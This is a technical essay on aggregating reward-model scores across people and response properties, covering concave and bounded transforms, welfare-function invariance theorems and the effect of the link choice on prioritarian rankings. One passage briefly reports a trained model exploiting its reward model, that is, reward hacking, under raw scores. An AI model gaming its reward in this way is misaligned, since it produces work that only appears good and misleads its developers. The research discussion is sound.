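When Wang and colleagues trained for both properties, they compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced more wins both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest total. The sampling result is better evidence for joint acceptability. Transforming a single score can't change which sampled response is best, so the gain must come from how the transform combines the two scores. However, a win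 requires being good enough on both properties, which is what the transform is meant to reward. The test doesn't measure whether users would prefer the more balanced responses.

### Why this is not a prioritarian sum

The sum in these experiments is over properties of a response and includes no measure of anyone's well-being. A low score means the response would often lose to the reference, so a poor answer to a contented user gets as much extra weight as an equally poor answer to someone in distress. Wang and colleagues distinguish their aim of satisfying every property from combining many people's conflicting preferences.

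Giving each person a separate score would not by itself make the sum of the transformed scores prioritarian. If people's judgments were independent, the sum would be the log-probability that everyone prefers the response to their own reference. If a response is much better than a badly off person's reference but slightly worse than a well-off person's, the transform gives more weight to a further improvement for the well-off person. This is because the weight depends on how each person's score compares with their reference, not on how well their life is going.

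### Power means of predicted agreement

An earlier project did apply concave functions across people. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short answers to questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" A 70-billion-parameter model drafted 16 statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one, based on what that person had written. The system then used a welfare function to combine the predictions for each statement and chose the statement with the highest result.

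The welfare functions were power means:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)), or (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n) when α = 1

Here uᵢ is the score for person i, and α is the degree of inequality aversion. With α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Judging by the lowest score is a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls. For positive scores and finite α above zero, W ranks statements in the same order as a prioritarian sum that uses the power form.

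Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants. Their training data give little support for this assumption. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then converted each person's ratings into pairs, discarded pairs that differed by a point or less, and trained the reward model to predict the preferred statement. A move from "disagree" to "neutral" therefore counted the same as a move from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each pair also came from one person, so the loss did nothing to put different people's scores on a common scale.

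Most power means, like the power form, require positive numbers, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains how Bakker and colleagues made the reward model's scores positive. If they used the scores unchanged with α = 1, two scores of −3 would have a geometric mean of 3 and rank above two scores of 2.

The method of conversion could affect the result. For example, again with α = 1, we can compare a pair of scores of 0 and 4 with a pair of 1.9 and 1.9. If we exponentiate the scores, the geometric means are 7.4 and 6.7, so the unequal pair ranks higher. The geometric mean of exponentials always ranks groups by their average raw score, so it doesn't penalize inequality in the scores. If we apply σ instead, the geometric means are 0.70 and 0.87, so the equal pair ranks higher.

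The missing detail doesn't affect the paper's main results, which use the plain average. It could have affected the training data, because Bakker and colleagues drew α at random when choosing which statements people would rate. Some later papers state the requirement explicitly. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* defines its power means only for strictly positive rewards, and *Projection Optimization* (2025), which applies a welfare function across objectives, assumes that rewards lie between zero and a fixed maximum.

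### No difference between welfare functions

On questions that divided the group, everyone agreed at least somewhat with the statement chosen by average predicted agreement in 40.8% of rounds. Without this selection step, the figure for the same language model was 31.9%.

The choice of welfare function made no such difference. Bakker and colleagues selected statements with the highest average, geometric mean or minimum predicted score, then asked participants to rate them. They expected each rule to do best by its own standard, so that statements chosen by minimum score would have the highest minimum rating, but no rule did. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, statements chosen by average score had higher minimum ratings than those chosen by minimum score, the opposite of what they expected.

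Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules led to similar outcomes because maximising the average already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. The set-up also left little room for the outcomes to differ. All the candidates came from one language model, and in the main evaluation, everyone in the group was on the same side of about half the questions.

Errors in the scores could explain why the average did better even on the minimum rating. Averaging over five people partly cancels the errors in their predicted scores, but the lowest score depends on a single prediction and may belong to the wrong person. If the reward model happens to give one participant low scores for every statement, the rule will follow that participant's preferences even when someone else dissents more strongly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence against prioritarian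 rules in general. It does show that changing α in the formula need not change how much the worst-off people benefit.

### From scores to rankings

Several of the same researchers later stopped adding scores across people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. It also writes candidate statements and predicts each person's preferences, but it combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. In an experiment, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

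According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Schulze method can combine the rankings. For each pair of statements, it counts how many people rank one above the other. It then uses the strongest chains of majority wins between statements to settle cycles. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one language model writes all the candidates.

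The essay calls it a "questionable assumption" that we can weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's. It also says that people could exploit a welfare function by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Rankings avoid both problems but discard any real information about intensity. If three people slightly prefer one statement and two people strongly prefer another, the first wins under a ranking-based method. A concave transform of each person's scores would not change this result, because it leaves each person's ranking unchanged.

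Later work on group statements has used both rankings and scores that are compared between people. *Habermolt* (2026), in which AI agents represent people in a deliberation, also uses Schulze rankings. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses questions from the Habermas Machine data but tries to help the least satisfied participant. It measures dissatisfaction by perplexity, which is higher when the language model representing a participant gives a statement a lower probability. Perplexity replaces reward scores here, but it also has to be comparable between people.

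### Concave transforms across properties

Most concave transforms since 2025 have combined properties of a response, although some of them use the vocabulary of risk. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a function that economists use for an individual's aversion to risk. Scores above a threshold τ bring diminishing returns, and scores below it incur a penalty with slope β. With the settings that worked best, τ = 0, β = 2 and logarithmic returns, the transform is

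u = log(r + 1) if r > 0, and u = 2r if r ≤ 0

They applied it only to the harmlessness score, added the raw helpfulness score, and trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the result. A larger Gemma model judged it against a model trained on the sum of the two raw scores. On harmlessness, more than half of the comparisons were ties, and the new model won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52%.

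This comparison is less demanding than Wang and colleagues' because the plain sum always weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally. Doubling the slope below the threshold also makes harmlessness count for more overall, so a plain sum that gave harmlessness more weight might have achieved some of the same gain. The diminishing returns seem to have mattered little, since harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly when Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed them. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, although pairwise comparisons don't give a score of zero the same meaning across prompts.

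Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call their method risk-sensitive, but it too combines several scores for one response. Each score Z is standardised, which means that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a group of responses to the same prompt. For M properties, the combined score is

−(1/k) log[(exp(−kZ₁) + … + exp(−kZ_M)) / M]

This ranks responses the same way as the exponential prioritarian form, with properties in place of people and k in place of α. A small k gives nearly the plain average, and a very large k gives nearly the lowest score. With k = 1, standardised scores of −1 and 1 combine to −0.43, while scores of 0 and 0 combine to 0. Standardising removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, but it also changes what a low score means. A response can score −1 on safety because it is less safe than the model's other attempts, even if all of them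 are safe enough.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, and another language model judged each response on 5 to 17 criteria. The criterion scores came from yes-or-no judgments, so the experiment doesn't test Bradley–Terry scores. On the HealthBench benchmark, their largest model reached 0.254 at its best point, compared with 0.207 when trained on the plain average of standardised scores. By the end of training, the gap had widened, with scores of 0.217 and 0.042. Training on a single overall score from the judge did nearly as well, reaching 0.242 at its best point.

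Concentrating on the weakest property also magnifies errors in measuring it. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's judgments with noise, the method gave that criterion 1.2 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting. Using only the lowest score gave it 2.1 times that weight.

### Bounded transforms

Other researchers limit rewards mainly to keep training stable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. This number is the predicted probability of beating the reference response, so its average over prompts is a predicted win rate. It levels off for very good responses, as log σ does, but also for very bad ones. It is therefore concave only above the reference, and below it the preference for equal scores reverses:

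| Scores relative to the reference | Raw total | Total of log σ | Total of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 4 | −0.71 | 1.48 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| −4 and 0 | −4 | −4.71 | 0.52 |
| −2 and −2 | −4 | −4.25 | 0.24 |

In the last two rows, σ ranks the unequal scores higher because raising one response to the level of the reference adds more to the predicted win rate than making two bad responses slightly less bad. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off people or avoid the worst responses therefore has reason not to use this transform.

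The bounded reward nevertheless did best in Fu and colleagues' tests. They trained another two-billion-parameter Gemma model on each type of reward and had a language model compare its responses with the starting model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with the bounded reward and 47.6% with Wang and colleagues' transform. With raw scores it was only 0.1%, because the model had learned to exploit the reward model.

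Curvature may not explain much of this difference. Rescaling the scores to lie between their running minimum and maximum, which involves no curvature, achieved a 67.0% win rate. Shrinking all the rewards has the same effect on the training objective as raising the penalty weight, and Fu and colleagues found that a heavier penalty also improved the win rate with raw scores. Their main comparison used the same penalty weight for every method, so, unlike the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it didn't match the models by distance from the starting model.

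Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to better learning by the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training and learns poorly when rewards are very large. The benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic, and less clear for a Qwen3 model whose training was stable on raw scores.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a similar curve from the effect of the divergence penalty. In its setup, a developer knows how much users value each response and chooses a reward that accounts for how the penalty will affect training. The best reward is a step function, with one value for responses below a threshold that depends on the prompt and a higher value for those above it. The paper recommends a smooth sigmoid instead, because a small error near the threshold could flip the reward under a step function. It proves that training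 on the reshaped reward serves users better than training on their true utilities. Here the developer flattens the top of the scale even though the original scores measure value correctly, so a flattened reward need not mean that further improvements are worth less to anyone.

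## Which transformed rankings survive a change of zero point or unit?

A concave transform can favour the worse off only if each person has a separate score. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) fits a separate reward to the comparisons of each party, which can be a person or a group. It then combines the parties' expected rewards using the isoelastic, or power-form, family of welfare functions. Its main example is Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' values.

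Fitting scores separately to each person's choices leaves each person's zero arbitrary, and the noise in those choices determines the unit. Many sets of scores therefore fit the choices equally well. If two of these sets rank a pair of policies differently, the ranking depends on a convention the developer picked, and we can't attribute it to people's choices.

### An example with two people

Suppose policy A gives two people average scores of 1 and 9, and policy B gives them 4 and 4.5. The sum of square roots is 4 for A and 4.12 for B, so B ranks higher. If we add 16 to every score, the sums become 9.12 and 9.00, and A ranks higher.

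The exponential form −Σexp(−u) favours B before and after we add 16 to every score, because this multiplies both totals by exp(−16). But if we add 10 to the first person's scores alone, the totals become −0.00014 for A and −0.011 for B, so it favours A. The table shows which policy each ranking favours after these and other changes.

| Change to the scores | Plain sum | Square roots | Product | Exponential form |
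|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B | B |
| Add 16 to everyone's | A | A | A | B |
| Divide everyone's by 20 | A | B | B | A |
| Add 10 to the first person's | A | A | A | A |
| Multiply the first person's by 5 | B | B | B | A |
| Halve the first person's | A | A | B | B |

A reversal can be justified. If the first person's life really became 10 units better under both policies, the second person would be worse off than the first, and anyone who favours the worse off would have good reason to switch to A. But separately fitted scores can change in this way when nothing has changed for either person.

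### Ratios of marginal weights

The table's pattern holds generally for additive rankings, which add up g(u) over people for some smooth, increasing function g. A small gain for someone at level u has weight g′(u), the slope of g. The ranking depends on how these weights compare between people:

g′(u₁) / g′(u₂)

If the ratio is 3, a small gain for the first person makes up for a loss three times as large for the second. A change of zero or unit preserves the ranking only if it preserves all these trade-offs.

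Suppose we add c to everyone's score. The trade-offs stay the same if

g′(u₁ + c) / g′(u₁) = g′(u₂ + c) / g′(u₂)

The shift must therefore multiply the weight at every level by the same factor, so g′(u) is proportional to exp(−αu) for some α. If α is zero, g is linear, and if α is positive, g is the exponential form. A negative α would favour the better off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, list the linear and exponential forms as the rankings that survive a common shift.

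Suppose all scores are positive and we multiply each one by k. By the same argument, the ranking survives only if g′(ku) / g′(u) is the same at every level u, so doubling a score always changes its weight by the same factor. The weight is then proportional to u^(−η), which gives the power forms, including the logarithm. The exponential form's ranking can change because dividing the scores by 20 has the same effect as dividing α by 20, and a small enough α makes the ranking almost utilitarian.

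Power forms therefore need a meaningful zero but no particular unit, and exponential forms need a meaningful unit but no particular zero. According to Nebel (2024), we could plausibly measure welfare on a ratio scale shared by everyone, but on nothing stronger. Power forms would work on such a scale, but exponential forms would need something more to fix the unit.

Scores below zero limit the choice further. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, extend the power form to negative numbers by using u^p for positive scores and −β|u|^p for negative ones. With p = 1/2, moving someone from −9 to −4 adds as much as moving someone from −1 to 0, so below zero the transform gives more weight to gains for the better off. The only members of this family that are averse to inequality everywhere have p = 1 and β above 1, which makes each point below zero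 count β times as much as a point above it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' transform for harmlessness scores has this shape when they leave out the diminishing returns.

Finally, suppose we can add c to one person's scores and leave everyone else's unchanged. The ratio stays the same only if g′(u₁ + c) = g′(u₁) for every c. The slope of g must then be constant, so the only additive ranking that survives is the one given by a linear sum.

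### Separate zeros and a common unit

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reach the same conclusion without assuming that the ranking is additive. They imagine a planner who has a utility number for each person in each of at least three social states. The planner wants a rule that ranks the states, whatever the numbers are. They impose four axioms:

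- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two states.
- Strong Pareto: if nobody is worse off in one state than in another, it is at least as good, and if someone is also better off, it is better.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people exchange utility functions.
- Invariance to individual origins: the ranking stays the same if we add a different constant to each person's utilities, or multiply everyone's by the same positive number.

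Only the utilitarian sum satisfies all four conditions. The proof adapts an argument by John Milnor and reduces states with equal totals to the same numbers.

Subtracting 1 from the first person's utilities and 6 from the second's turns A's (1, 9) into (0, 3) and another policy's (4, 6) into (3, 0). These are equally good by anonymity, so (1, 9) and (4, 6) must be too if the ranking survives a change of zero points. But (4, 6) is better than B's (4, 4.5) by strong Pareto, so A is better than B, and the ranking can't give extra weight to the person at 1.

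Blackorby and colleagues prove that even if everyone's scores share a meaningful unit, only the plain sum gives a ranking that survives separate shifts of each person's zero point. This case most closely resembles a set of Bradley–Terry models, one for each person, that all set the noise scale to 1.

If each person's zero is arbitrary, we can't tell who is worse off, so no rule can favour the person who is. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the invariance axiom itself builds in utilitarianism's lack of concern for how utility is distributed, so the theorem is not a moral argument for ignoring inequality.

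In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), Maskin calls their assumption about comparisons "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a similar result when the planner can compare levels as well as gains. Everyone then shares one zero and one unit, but both are still conventions. Maskin adds two conditions: continuity, so that tiny changes in utility can't cause sudden changes in the ranking, and separability, so that people who are equally well off in both states don't affect how the states rank. With three or more people, only the plain sum satisfies these conditions together with strong Pareto and anonymity. This is because the marginal weights must be exponential for the ranking to survive a common shift and power functions for it to survive a common change of unit, and only constant weights are both.

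A planner who can compare levels can still favour the worse off by giving up separability. Suppose the worse-off person's score counts twice. A then gets 2 × 1 + 9 = 11 and B gets 2 × 4 + 4.5 = 12.5, so B wins. B still wins if everyone's scores shift by the same amount or change unit together. With more people, though, someone whom the choice does not affect can change the result, because their level helps determine other people's ranks, and so their weights. The ranking can also change if each person has a separate zero. Adding 10 to only the first person's scores makes the second the worse-off person under both policies, and A wins by 29 to 23.

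### Separate units as well

If each person's unit is also arbitrary, even the plain sum fails. Multiplying the first person's scores by 5 changes A's total from 10 to 14 and B's from 8.5 to 24.5, so B now ranks above A. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that if we strengthen the invariance axiom to allow a different unit for each person, no rule can satisfy it together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that without anonymity, the only remaining rules are dictatorships, in which the ranking follows one person's strict preferences whatever anyone else wants.

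The two-person example is enough to show the contradiction. Multiplying the first person's scores by 1.5 and adding 3 turns A into (4.5, 9) and B into (9, 4.5), so anonymity makes A and B equally good. A third policy, C, gives (5, 5) on the original scale. Adding 4 to the first person's original scores turns A into (5, 9) and C into (9, 5), so A and C are equally good too. B and C must then be equally good, but both people are better off under C.

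A comparison of two policies involves only two numbers per person, and we can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order by choosing a zero and a unit. Blackorby and Bossert use this fact to show that cardinal utilities without comparisons between people give the planner no more usable information than preference orders do. Sen's result therefore follows from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no satisfactory rule can combine preference orders alone.

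Setting everyone's noise scale to 1 fixes the unit of each person's scores, so a developer can add them up. To treat that sum as total well-being, the developer must assume that one unit of noise represents the same amount of well-being for everyone.

### Sums of scores and products of strengths

Even if we accept the noise unit and rank policies by the plain sum of scores, we can describe the ranking in two ways. Bradley–Terry scores are logarithms of strengths, so

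r₁ + … + rₙ = log(w₁ × … × wₙ)

Adding scores ranks policies in the same order as multiplying strengths. Suppose the numbers in the example are strengths, 1 and 9 under A and 4 and 4.5 under B. The scores are then 0 and 2.20 under A, and 1.39 and 1.50 under B.

| Ranking | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths | 10 | 8.5 | A |
| Product of strengths | 9 | 18 | B |
| Sum of scores | 2.20 | 2.89 | B |

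If scores measure well-being, the sum of scores is utilitarian. If strengths measure well-being, the same sum is prioritarian, because each score is the logarithm of a strength, so a small gain in well-being counts twice as much for someone with half the strength. People's pairwise choices are the same under either interpretation.

The two families of transforms match up in the same way. Applying the exponential form to a score gives

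−exp(−αr) = −w^(−α)

This is the power form of the strength with η = 1 + α, apart from a constant factor. Adding a constant to someone's scores multiplies their strengths by a positive number, so a result about separate zeros for scores is also a result about separate units for strengths. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) use this substitution to prove that if utilities are positive and each person has a separate unit, the only rankings that survive are products, in which people may have different exponents. The proof also assumes continuity and strong Pareto. With anonymity, the exponents must be equal, which gives Nash welfare. This is why the product in the first table still favours B when we rescale the first person's scores.

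Blackorby and colleagues' general condition for using a transformed sum is that the transformed numbers g(u) have a common unit, although each person can have a separate zero. They think such a scale is hard to justify unless g is linear. Strengths may be an exception, because if we accept the noise unit as common, the choices determine each person's log strengths up to a constant. A developer could then use a logarithmic prioritarian sum of strengths but not a utilitarian one, since the plain sum depends on an arbitrary factor for each person. This is not a reason to think strengths measure well-being.

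### Measuring gains from a reference response

Subtracting a reference response's score removes each person's arbitrary zero point, just as it removes the constant for each prompt. We can then apply a square root or another concave function to the gains, r − r_ref, and the ranking stays the same even if each person's scores shift by a different constant.

This is consistent with the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers because it violates their independence axiom. The ranking of two policies now depends on people's scores for a third option, the reference. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025), a guide for engineers who combine different people's costs, replaces independence with a weaker axiom that allows one fixed benchmark. An acceptable ranking then exists even if everyone has a separate zero and unit. It ranks policies by the product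 of people's gains over the benchmark, again with possible exponents. When the exponents are all 1, doubling one person's scores doubles the product for every policy, so the order stays the same.

If people share a unit, a planner can use any of the power forms, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) does in a study of road tolls. Wang and colleagues' log σ is not a power form, so the shared unit must also have a fixed meaning, which the choice noise gives it in a Bradley–Terry model. If both people's reference scores are zero, the sum of log σ over people favours B in the example, but it favours A after we divide every gain by 20.

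Most power forms also require gains to be positive. In the road study, each traveller's reference is the cost at which they would give up the trip, so everyone who travels has a positive gain. Gains for chatbots are not guaranteed to be positive, and multiplying negative gains causes the same problem as taking the geometric mean of negative scores.

The choice of reference can also reverse the ranking. If both people give the reference a score of 0, the gains are (1, 9) for A and (4, 4.5) for B, and B has the larger sum of square roots. If the developer chooses a much worse reference that both people score at −16, the gains become (17, 25) and (20, 20.5), and A has the larger sum. Adding 16 to the scores caused the same reversal, but the developer can explain and defend a choice of reference. With any reference, a small gain doesn't necessarily mean that someone is badly off.

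### Common utility units

A reference removes the arbitrary zeros but leaves open whether a gain of one point means the same for everyone. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define a common unit that generalises the role of a tradable good. In their simplest example, each person's utility is the quantity of one good plus a personal function of another. One more unit of the first good raises everyone's utility by exactly 1, so one unit of it can serve as the common unit.

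In general, their unit is a family of changes φₜ to the state of society, which we can describe without knowing anyone's preferences. A change of size s followed by one of size t must have the same effect as a single change of size s + t. The utilities share this unit if, for every person i, every state x and every feasible t,

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

Caradonna and Raines prove that every sufficiently smooth utility function has such a unit, and that choosing a unit for a person's preferences fixes the utility function except for its zero. They also show that, under a mild regularity condition, a group has a common unit exactly when, at every state, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. On profiles with a common unit, a planner who accepts the four axioms of d'Aspremont and Gevers must again rank states by the unweighted sum of people's utilities. The common unit justifies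 comparing people's gains, whereas d'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that the planner could compare them.

The only transformations that preserve a common unit in every case are those that multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a constant, which can differ from person to person. Applying the same concave function to each person's utility can destroy the common unit.

These results apply to states that vary continuously in at least two dimensions, and to smooth utilities that some small change can always increase. A list of separate chatbot responses doesn't meet these conditions, but a chatbot's probabilities over three or more possible responses can. Caradonna and Raines also say that their theory is "not a positive theory of utility". A common unit lets a planner compare people's gains consistently, but it does not show that people experience those gains equally.

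The noise scale describes how a person chooses, not a change to the responses, so it is not a unit in their sense. A one-point gain gives everyone the same predicted win rate, but producing that gain may require a different change to the response for each person. One of their examples looks similar to the Bradley–Terry model because each person's utility includes the log-odds of winning a good prize. Those odds belong to a lottery that everyone faces, so shifting probability from bad prizes to good ones raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Bradley–Terry odds come from one person's choices, so making the same change to a response for everyone need not raise each person's odds equally.

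Scores measured in units of noise may still have a common unit, but for reasons unrelated to the noise. Suppose a chatbot gives one of three responses, a, b or c. The first person scores b one point above the other two, and the second person scores c one point above the other two. Moving a probability of t from a to b, and another t from a to c, raises both people's expected scores by t, so the scores meet the definition of having a common unit. If we multiply the first person's scores by 10, we can move t/10 from a to b and t from a to c, and both expected scores again rise by t. The rescaled scores therefore also have a common unit, although the first person now counts ten times as much when we add the two people's scores.

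The test is easy to pass here because the chatbot can please each person separately. It is harder to pass when there are many people and few ways to vary the responses, or when two people have the same preferences but differently curved utilities.

Different units can lead to different theories of welfare. Caradonna and Raines show this for preferences over lotteries. If the unit is a move of a fixed amount of probability between outcomes, welfare is a weighted sum of expected utilities. If the unit is a scaling of the probabilities away from the worst outcome, welfare is a sum of logarithms of people's expected gains over that outcome, which is Nash welfare. Both are utilitarian sums in their own units, and they leave the choice between such units to further economic or moral arguments.

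## Can the choice of noise distribution reverse a prioritarian ranking?

A developer's choice of link function can by itself change which of two policies ranks higher. This can happen even when everyone's scores start from a shared status quo, a point of score counts equally whoever gains it, and a higher score means that a person is better off.

### Two policies and two links

Ana and Ben each compare two policies, X and Y, with the status quo many times. Ana chooses X over the status quo 99.9% of the time and Y 95%. Ben chooses X 20% of the time and Y 80%. The table converts these win rates into scores under the logistic and probit links.

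| Policy and link | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, logits | 6.91 | −1.39 | 5.52 |
| Y, logits | 2.94 | 1.39 | 4.33 |
| X, probits | 3.09 | −0.84 | 2.25 |
| Y, probits | 1.64 | 0.84 | 2.49 |

X has the higher sum of logits and Y has the higher sum of probits, although both links reproduce all four win rates exactly. In moving from Y to X, Ana gains 3.96 logits and Ben loses 2.77, but in probits Ana gains 1.45 and Ben loses 1.68. Changing the unit can't remove the disagreement, because multiplying every probit by the same positive number leaves Y ahead.

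In Stern's races, the first competitor to reach a target number of points wins. A target of one point gives the logistic link, and the link approaches the probit as the target rises. X has the higher sum when the target is four points or fewer, and Y has the higher sum when it is five or more.

With the other three rates fixed, the two links disagree only when Ana chooses X between 99.67% and 99.96% of the time. In that range, X has the higher sum of logits and Y has the higher sum of probits. Distinguishing those two rates takes thousands of comparisons. If the true rate is 99.9%, X has a 37% chance of winning all of 1,000 comparisons, and then no finite score would fit best. If Ana and Ben press the wrong button 1% of the time, that 99.9% is recorded as 98.9%, and Y has the higher sum under both links.

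### A small amount of priority

We can also reverse the logistic ranking by giving priority to the worse off. The exponential form ranks policies by

−Σ exp(−κr)

where r is a person's logit and κ is the coefficient of inequality aversion. At κ = 0.05 this gives −1.780 for X and −1.796 for Y, so X still ranks higher. At κ = 0.1 it gives −1.650 and −1.615, and Y ranks higher. The change comes at about κ = 0.073, where someone one logit below another person gets only 7.6% more weight.

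If we apply the same formula to probits, Y ranks higher at every positive κ. A prioritarian with κ = 0.05 would therefore choose X after fitting a logistic model and Y after fitting a probit model. Someone who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether Y came first because the developer favoured the worse off or because they assumed normal noise.

The two changes are also similar in size. Under X, Ana is 8.3 logits above Ben. At κ = 0.073, a small gain in logits for Ben counts 1.83 times as much as an equal gain for Ana. If we instead replace logits with probits, Ben's gain counts 1.93 times as much as Ana's.

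### The curve from probits to logits

To see where the figure of 1.93 comes from, write the logit L as a function of the probit score z that predicts the same win rate:

L(z) = log[Φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))]

Here Φ is the probit link. Let φ be its slope, the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. Differentiating gives

L′(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) + φ(z) / Φ(z) = h(z) + h(−z)

where h(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)). Statisticians call h the hazard rate of the normal distribution, and its reciprocal is the Mills ratio. At the status quo, z is zero and the slope is 4φ(0), or about 1.6. This is the factor that matches the two scales near even odds.

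The curvature is

L″(z) = h′(z) − h′(−z)

If h is strictly convex, its slope h′ increases with z, so L″ is positive when z is positive and negative when z is negative. *Approximating Mills ratio* (Gasull and Utzet, 2013) proves that h is strictly convex for positive z and credits the original proofs to Sampford and Shenton. The argument also needs convexity for negative z, because it compares h′ at z and −z. *Convolution of beta prime distribution* (2021) proves convexity on the whole real line.

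The logit is therefore concave in the probit score below the status quo and convex above it. A plain sum of logits is a sum of L(z), so it acts as a prioritarian sum of probit scores for people below the status quo. Above the status quo, it gives more weight to gains for people who are already better off.

| Win rate | Size of probit | Size of logit | Slope L′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
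| 80% or 20% | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.75 |
| 95% or 5% | 1.64 | 2.94 | 2.17 |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 3.37 |

The slope is the rate at which a person's logits rise with a small gain in probits. Under X it is 3.37 for Ana and 1.75 for Ben, a ratio of 1.93. People near the status quo have the lowest slope, so a sum of logits gives them the least weight per probit.

The effect grows without limit. Gasull and Utzet give an expansion of the Mills ratio that starts 1/z − 1/z³. Its first term is enough to show that, for large positive z,

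L(z) ≈ z²/2 + log z + 0.92

and the negative tail is the mirror image. The logit thus grows roughly with the square of the probit. At z = 3.09 the approximation gives 6.82, close to the exact 6.91. The slope in this range is about z, so the weight on a gain in probits keeps rising as a person's win rate approaches 100%.

Comparing the normal and logistic distributions is one case of a general ordering of symmetric distributions by kurtosis, which is roughly the weight of their centre and tails relative to their shoulders. *Centre-free kurtosis orderings for asymmetric distributions* (Eberl and Klar, 2022) attributes the usual ordering to van Zwet (1964). This ordering places a distribution G above F if G⁻¹(F(x)) is a convex function of x above the median. For link functions, G⁻¹(F(x)) converts a score under link F into the score under link G that predicts the same win rate. Whenever G ranks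 above F, moving from F to G has the distributive effect we found for probits and logits.

The size of the effect depends on the noise distribution. Under the Laplace link, for example, a positive logit r corresponds to a score of log[(1 + exp(r)) / 2]. The slope of this function is σ(r), which rises from 1/2 at the status quo towards 1, so replacing logits with Laplace scores can at most double the relative weight of someone far above the status quo.

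### The same change below the status quo

Normal noise does not always help the worse off, as two unpopular policies, S and T, illustrate. Ana chooses S over the status quo 0.1% of the time and T 5% of the time, while Ben chooses S 80% of the time and T 20% of the time. T spares Ana the worst outcome but is worse for Ben.

The sums of logits are −5.52 for S and −4.33 for T, so T ranks higher. The sums of probits are −2.25 for S and −2.49 for T, so S ranks higher. This time the logistic link gives the ranking that a prioritarian would favour. If we apply the exponential form to the probits, T ranks above S once κ exceeds about 0.065 per probit.

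Summing logits is equivalent to summing a curved transform of probits, and the same holds in the other direction with the curvature reversed. We could call one of these the plain utilitarian sum only if we knew which scale measured well-being, and we can't learn that from how well a link fits people's choices.

### Functions of the predicted probability

A ranking does not depend on the link if it is computed only from p, the predicted probability that a person chooses a policy over a named reference. Two links that both fit the observed win rates give the same p and therefore the same ranking.

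One such formula adds up log p, which gives −1.61 for X and −0.27 for Y. If Ana and Ben choose independently, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that both prefer the policy to the status quo, which is 20% for X and 76% for Y. The centred log-sigmoid transform of Wang and colleagues is log p for a logistic model. For a probit model, the developer would have to use log Φ(z) instead, because log σ of a probit score is not the logarithm of the model's predicted probability.

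A developer who avoids the link must still choose which function of p to use. The log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], is also a function of p, so the developer could fit a probit model, convert its predictions into log-odds and add them up, and X would rank higher again. The developer would then have chosen log-odds as a measure of value, and would have to defend that choice directly instead of presenting it as a fact about noise.

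Formulas of this kind score a policy by its probability of being chosen over a reference, which may be a poor guide to how much the policy helps. Suppose two medical treatments both beat no treatment almost every time, and patients choose the second over the first 90% of the time. If the first has a logit of 6.9 against no treatment, the Bradley–Terry model gives the second a logit of 9.1. Their values of log p are −0.0010 and −0.0001. The second treatment therefore scores only 0.0009 higher, even though patients clearly recognise it as better, because both treatments easily beat the reference. A reference that was harder to beat would separate them, but the result would then depend on how hard to beat the developer made it.

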